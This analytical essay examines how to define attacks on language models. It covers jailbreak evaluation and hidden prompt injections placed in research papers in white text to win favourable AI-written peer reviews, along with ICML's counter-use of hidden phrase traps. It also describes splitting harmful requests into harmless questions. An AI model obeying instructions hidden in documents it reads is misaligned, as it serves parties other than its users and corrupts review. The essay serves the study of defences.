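| Search for attacks | Follows the gradient and beats human attackers | Works poorly on text; people find stronger attacks |
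| Defences | Training against attacks; some mathematical proofs | Training on known attacks, filters, random changes to the input |
| Check on usefulness | Accuracy on a test set | Performance on an open-ended range of tasks |
| Repeating a test | The model stays the same | The company may update the model without notice |

Researchers limited the changes to a picture so that its original label would still be correct. Attacks on language models have no similar limit on inputs because developers want to prevent certain outputs, such as instructions for making a bomb, whatever the user types. There is no original input to preserve, so there is no obvious distance to measure.

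Without any limit, the definition includes inputs whose outputs tell the user nothing new. For example, a user can type a forbidden passage and ask the model to repeat it. The output breaks the policy even though the user already had the text.

Testers often use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that such judges are less reliable than people and that some count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless. An attacker may also fool the judge. A developer could even build the same judge into the defence and block every output it flags as harmful, which would guarantee a perfect score.

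The claim that people beat automated attacks is based on work from 2024 and may be out of date. The argument about definitions is stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections. Rando and colleagues list defining success as a difficulty for both in a summary table, but they also write that the goal of an injection is often clear and that testers can measure it directly.

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have finally turned to real ones. That shift is close to what Gilmer and colleagues asked for in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real weakness is valuable even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. For basic research, however, they recommend going back to small, formal problems, because researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving the vaguer ones.

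Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassification. An image model has to label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain content altogether. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless questions. No single question or answer then breaks the policy, and a student writing an essay might ask the same questions in the same order.

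The remaining objections are that newer models are harder to attack, and that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues partly agree with both, but say that these changes improve the average case more than the worst case, and that complicated, secret defences are hard to test. How much the worst case matters depends on the harm. A company that wants fewer rude replies can accept a lower average rate, but a single success may be enough for someone trying to build a weapon.

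### White text in research papers

*'Positive review only'* (Nikkei Asia, July 2025) reported that 17 manuscripts on a public server contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. Conferences and journals ask other researchers to review papers before accepting them, and some reviewers have an LLM do the work. The instructions were in white text or tiny type to hide them from people while keeping them readable to a model. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

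*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such papers from a search of the same server a week later. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same search on four other servers found none. *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The idea may have spread from a social media post the previous November, which suggested "extra guidance for the LLM" for people getting harsh AI-written reviews.

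The people responsible gave different accounts of what the text was for:

- A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that the text was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw the paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The university said it hadn't known about the practice and didn't tolerate it.
- A co-author at Waseda University in Japan called the text "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI", and argued that it was a check on reviewers who broke the rules.
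- The National University of Singapore described its researchers' text as an attempt to influence AI-generated reviews, as The Star's *‘Give a positive review’* (2025) reported. The paper came out of peer review. The university added that the text would have no effect if reviewers didn't use AI.
- A co-author of two other papers said that a colleague had inserted the text without his knowledge, according to Wu (2025), in *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers*.

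Lin rejects the claim that these were traps. An author who only wanted to expose AI use could have told the model to review a different paper, which would have been obvious and would not have benefited the author. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help their authors. Lin adds that a failed attempt is still misconduct because the intent to manipulate "defines the ethical breach", much as Goodfellow counts failed attempts as adversarial examples.

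The instructions were also badly suited to catching anyone, because honest reviewers write favourable reviews too. Suppose 10% of reviewers use AI, the hidden text makes 90% of their reviews positive, and 30% of honest reviews are positive anyway. If a paper gets a positive review, the chance that AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3} = 25\%$$

An author who accused every friendly reviewer would be wrong three times out of four. The five papers that contained instructions for the model to praise their "exceptional novelty" might have produced a recognisable phrase, but their authors could have chosen a rarer phrase that didn't flatter the papers.

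The evidence that the instructions worked is mixed. Lin cites experiments by Ye and colleagues in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The university magazine Cursor reported in *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* that a Dutch news agency tried a hidden instruction and found that it worked. In Lin's own test, the hidden text made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the reviewer asks for.

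A favourable AI review isn't proof of an injection. Wu reports that some tools in the same research wrote a generic positive review when researchers gave them a blank file. If a reviewer accidentally uploaded a corrupted file, such a review would be an ordinary error in response to an innocent request. The tools also favoured longer papers and well-known authors. A cynical author could pad a paper to exploit the preference for length, and it would look like a paper that was unintentionally wordy.

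### Conference organisers use the same method

ICML's organisers responded in 2025 with a rule based on purpose. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, they said it was misconduct for an author to hide a prompt intended to win a favourable review. They compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. But they said hidden prompts intended to detect LLM use were acceptable.

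A year later, they used such prompts themselves. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the conference put hidden instructions into every submitted paper:

1. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases.
2. For each paper, they drew two of the phrases at random.
3. They added hidden text to the PDF, telling any LLM to include both phrases in its review.
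4. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match.

The random draw protects honest reviewers, whatever they would have written. If a review happens to contain $k$ of the $N$ phrases in the dictionary, the chance that these include both of the phrases drawn for that paper is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

With $k = 10$ and $N = 170{,}000$, this is about 1 in 320 million. The organisers put the chance at 0.0001 that they would wrongly flag even one of the reviews by reviewers who had to avoid LLMs.

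They found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of these reviewers. The true number of violations was probably higher, because most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, but not always, and a reviewer could remove the phrases. Agarwal and colleagues write that the method may catch only the most careless cases.

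NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did something similar in 2026, and at least one reviewer wrongly blamed a paper's authors. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reported that Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the hidden text when he converted the paper to a Word document. He couldn't tell from the text who had inserted it, but he thought the authors had, and at first he rejected the paper. He changed his mind after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and read other reviewers' posts about them.

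### A test that becomes an attack

The wording of a hidden instruction is good evidence of its purpose, but not proof. An organiser could write a fake paper with an obvious fatal flaw, hide "give a positive review only" in it and see which reviewers praised it. No competent human reviewer would, so the instruction from the 2025 manuscripts would in this case be a reasonable test for reviews written by a language model.

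A neutral phrase can also serve an attack. An author could hide a request for two rare words in a paper, then report reviewers whose AI-written reviews were harsh and stay silent about those whose reviews were kind. If the organisers deleted the harsh reviews, the author would gain from a trap that looks just like ICML's. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would want to know whether the author had told the organisers about the trap beforehand and reported every reviewer it caught.

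ICML's current rules avoid some of this. Its *Peer-review Ethics* page forbids authors from any attempt at prompt injection, which it defines as inserting text "with the intention to manipulate LLMs, for instance, to obtain a favorable review". A favourable review is only an example, so the rule probably covers an author's neutral trap too. The organisers' own phrases also manipulate LLMs, but the rule is in the guidelines for authors, so whether text is permitted now depends partly on the role of the person who inserts it.

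An injection can lead ICML to reject all of an author's submissions. Somebody must have intended the manipulation, but a co-author who knew nothing about it can still lose papers.

### The same question from different people

Chatbots often receive identical requests for different reasons. Someone whose dog has swallowed some tablets might ask how many would be fatal, and so might someone who wants to poison a neighbour's dog. Asking for a reason doesn't help much because the poisoner can claim to be a vet.

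A developer can decide whether to answer without knowing who is who, as an operator can with attacked and ordinary images. Let $p$ be the share of people who ask with bad intent, $b$ the benefit of the answer to each honest user, and $h$ the extra harm it allows each of the others to do. Answering does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the harm $h$ is 1,000 times the benefit, the developer should answer only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people who ask mean harm. But $h$ includes only the harm that the answer adds. If the fatal dose is printed on the packet, $h$ is small, and the developer can answer even if a much larger share of the people who ask mean harm.

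So the intentions of the whole group affect what the policy should be, even though the model can't tell what any one user intends. Under the 2017 definition, the poisoner's question might be an adversarial example and the owner's wouldn't be, but that distinction doesn't help the developer decide how the model should respond.

### Defining failure by a written policy

One alternative is to ignore the user's purpose and call an output a failure if it breaks a written policy. The policy gives testers a written version of the designer's specification, one possible standard for a mistake. It covers harmful answers to innocent questions as well as jailbreaks, and two testers can apply it to the same output without investigating the user.

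ICML used a written policy to define a reviewer's offence, although it used intent to define an author's. The organisers assigned each reviewer to Policy A, which banned LLMs, or Policy B, which allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. They acted only against reviewers who had agreed to Policy A, and wrote that they were making no judgement about "the reviewers' intentions".

The reviewers' rule was easy to apply because whether somebody had used an LLM is a matter of fact. Policies for chatbots often depend on words such as "harm". Rando and colleagues note that even people may be unable to judge whether a set of bomb instructions would work, unless they are experts. A judge without that expertise can only record that the answer looks dangerous.

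In 2024, 46% of leading medical journals banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance, according to a study that Lin cites. The same AI-written review could therefore violate the rules at one journal and be acceptable at another. Applying each journal's own policy is reasonable for enforcement, but a researcher who compares two chatbots needs to judge both by the same policy. Otherwise, the chatbot with the vaguer policy may look safer.

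A developer can satisfy any list of forbidden outputs by making the model refuse everything. The policy therefore also has to include what the model should do for honest users, and testers have to measure whether the model follows both parts. The policy can still be wrong. For example, if it forbids telling a dog owner that her pet needs urgent treatment, a model that follows the policy fails her.

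### Defining failure by who may give instructions

The alternative is to ask whose instructions the model should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls the parties Claude should help its "principals": Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Under a definition based on authority, a prompt injection succeeds when a model obeys someone who is not one of its principals and has no permission from them.

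This handles the hidden text without any dispute about motives. When a reviewer gives a paper to an LLM, the reviewer is the user. Neither the paper's authors nor the conference organisers are principals of that model, so it has failed if it obeys either of them, whether the text asks for praise or for two odd phrases.

ICML's method therefore depends on a security flaw. If developers train models to ignore instructions in uploaded files, authors will lose a way to manipulate reviews, and organisers will lose a way to catch reviewers who use AI. Whether a more robust model is good depends on whose aims it blocks, as with the protesters who hide from face recognition.

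Authority has a practical advantage over intent because it depends only on where text came from. Software can record that one passage came from the user's keyboard and another from an uploaded file, but not why somebody wrote them.

The line between data and instructions isn't always clear, however. If a user says "fill in this form as the notes at the top explain", she has given the notes some authority, and the model has to work out how much. Entering her address seems to be within that authority, but entering her password probably isn't.

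A document can also mislead a model without instructing it. An author could write in plain view that a paper's results are groundbreaking, and a model reviewing the paper might repeat the claim without checking it. The review would be poor, but not because the model had followed an instruction in the paper.

A definition based on authority fits jailbreaks less well because the user is a principal. To cover jailbreaks, the definition also needs a written policy that states the developer's limits on what each principal may ask for.

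### Which of the 2018 rules still apply

Most of the rules that Gilmer and colleagues proposed can still be filled in. The entries below are plausible assumptions for two cases.

| Rule | Hidden request for praise in a paper | Jailbreak of a commercial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A favourable review | Output that the policy forbids |
| Knowledge | Neither the reviewer's model nor his request | The model's answers |
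| Starting point | The authors' own paper | None |
| Action space | Text that a model reads and a person overlooks | Any text |
| Human observers | A reviewer who would object | None, unless somebody checks the logs |
| Order of play | The authors submit, then the reviewer chooses a model | The company releases the model, then may change it |
| Repetition | At the next conference | Until the company closes the account |

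"The attacker may submit any text" is a clear rule, although Rando and colleagues treat unlimited inputs as an obstacle to definition. Gilmer and colleagues had a category for unconstrained attackers. But the rule doesn't give testers a convenient way to compare two defences, since they can't try every text.

The hidden request is close to the case in which an attacker needs a change that people can't detect, for which Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example. The authors want this particular paper accepted, so they can't start from another, and a visible request would give them away. The match isn't exact, because in the 2018 category the attacker starts from a random example. The change is also hidden only from people who read the PDF in the usual way. Auer found the hidden text in one paper when he opened it in Word.

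The rules assume that somebody knows the correct answer, which is the hardest entry to supply. A paper containing hidden text that requests a favourable review may deserve one, so the review may contain no mistake. A tester can instead have the model review the paper many times with the hidden text and many times without it, and compare the average scores. This applies the prediction-change definition to text, and it measures the effect of the hidden request without requiring a judgement of the paper's quality. A jailbreak written from scratch has no original version to compare with, so the tester has to judge the response against the policy.
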